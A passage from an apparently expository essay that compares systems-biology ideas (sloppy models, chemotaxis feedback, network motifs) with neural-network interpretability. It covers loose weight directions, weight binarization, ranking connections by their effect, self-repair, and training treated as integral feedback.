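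The objection is sound, because a collection of successes cannot show how common success is. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's 15 per cent is more informative than a handpicked circuit because it comes from a random sample. Wentworth's argument also depends on noise. Cells need designs like the double-acting receptor because their protein levels vary, but a network's weights are fixed after training. Dropout adds some noise during training, and handling varied text requires another kind of reliability, but neither gives the same reason to expect the designs in Alon's book.

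### Loose parameters in neural networks

Systems biologists often had to make predictions without knowing a model's parameters, and research on sloppy models showed why they could. Interpretability researchers know every parameter, but they have a related problem in deciding what each one means. Suppose a neuron multiplies a positive input by 2 and a later layer multiplies the result by 3. Weights of 1 and 6 would give the same output. Only the product matters here, much as only a ratio mattered for the baseline in chemotaxis, so the size of either weight means little on its own.

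Larger networks have many loose directions of this kind. In 2016 and 2017 Levent Sagun and colleagues computed the Hessians of small trained networks and found a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. In 2018 Chunyuan Li and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 199,210 parameters but let the parameters change along only 750 random directions. The classifier still reached 90 per cent of the usual performance.

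Jialin Mao, Pratik Chaudhari, James Sethna and colleagues (2024) connected this work with sloppy models, which Sethna had helped study in biology. They described each image classifier by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, not by its weights, and followed those probabilities through training. Networks with different designs, sizes and training methods all stayed close to the same low-dimensional surface, and larger networks followed similar paths faster. This is a regularity in what networks learn, of the sort Sarfati hoped to find, but two networks can give the same probabilities at every stage with completely different weights.

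Studying only the stiff directions would also be a mistake. In 2024 Minhak Song, Kwangjun Ahn and Chulhee Yun restricted each training step to the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, and the loss stopped falling. When they instead removed those directions from each step, training worked about as well as usual. Most of the learning evidently happened along directions that look loose at any one moment.

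How much the exact values of a network's weights matter depends on its task. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) replaced every weight in small image classifiers with +1 or −1, according to its sign. A network that distinguished 0 from 7 still worked well, but one that distinguished 7 from 9 did no better than chance. Removing the second network's smallest weights before the replacement restored much of its accuracy, probably because the replacement had made negligible weights as strong as important ones.

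A large weight can have a negligible effect too. In Turner and colleagues' model, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model usually override this connection, and its effect on the output is about a thousandth of that of the most influential connections from the same token. The effects of such connections span ten orders of magnitude with no natural gap, much like the eigenvalues of the biological models.

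Removing the 70 per cent of connections with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.01. However, tens of millions of helpful connections remained, so Turner and colleagues think researchers need better units as well as a better way to rank connections. A researcher who wants to read weights should at least rank them by their effect on the output rather than their size. This ranking is still an average, so like the Jacobian lens, it can miss what matters only for a rare prompt.

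### Where a language model has feedback

A language model processes each token in one pass through its layers, and a late layer cannot alter what an early one has already done. A feedback loop like the methylation loop in chemotaxis therefore cannot operate during that pass.

Self-repair within one forward pass therefore resembles an incoherent feed-forward loop more than integral feedback. A head raises an answer's score directly and lowers it indirectly through heads that oppose it, but no mechanism measures the error left by an ablation and keeps correcting until the error is zero. This fits the finding that self-repair is usually partial. The chemotaxis equations would wrongly predict that the score returns to its original value.

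Feedback does occur when the model generates text, because each new token becomes part of its input. Later tokens can also use stored activations from earlier ones, but information from a late layer can return to an early layer only through the chosen token. A choice among 130,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits, so each pass through this loop returns little information, though a long answer takes thousands of passes.

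The loop can amplify errors as well as correct them. In 2019 Ari Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made a language model more likely to repeat it again, which is positive feedback of the kind seen in developing cells. Correction is also easy to test, because a researcher can insert a mistake into a model's written reasoning and see whether the model recovers. If it first writes a sentence such as "that can't be right", the researcher can delete the sentence and run the model again from that point, which interrupts the feedback loop more cleanly than biologists usually can.

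Training is the closest match to chemotaxis. After many steps, a weight equals its starting value minus the sum of all the corrections:

w(T) = w(0) − η · Σ ∂L/∂w

The number of methylated receptors follows an equation of the same form. The match is exact for a constant b that a network adds to its output y, if the loss is ½(y − target)². The correction to b is then proportional to the error, y − target, so training will cancel any steady disturbance to the output.

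Ablating part of a network after training is like measuring a gene knockout before the cells have had time to evolve. If engineers suppress a feature while training continues, the other weights can adjust and will tend to restore whatever still lowers the loss. Engineers who penalise an unwanted internal pattern during training should therefore check whether the associated behaviour has come back by another route, since the pattern may no longer show it.
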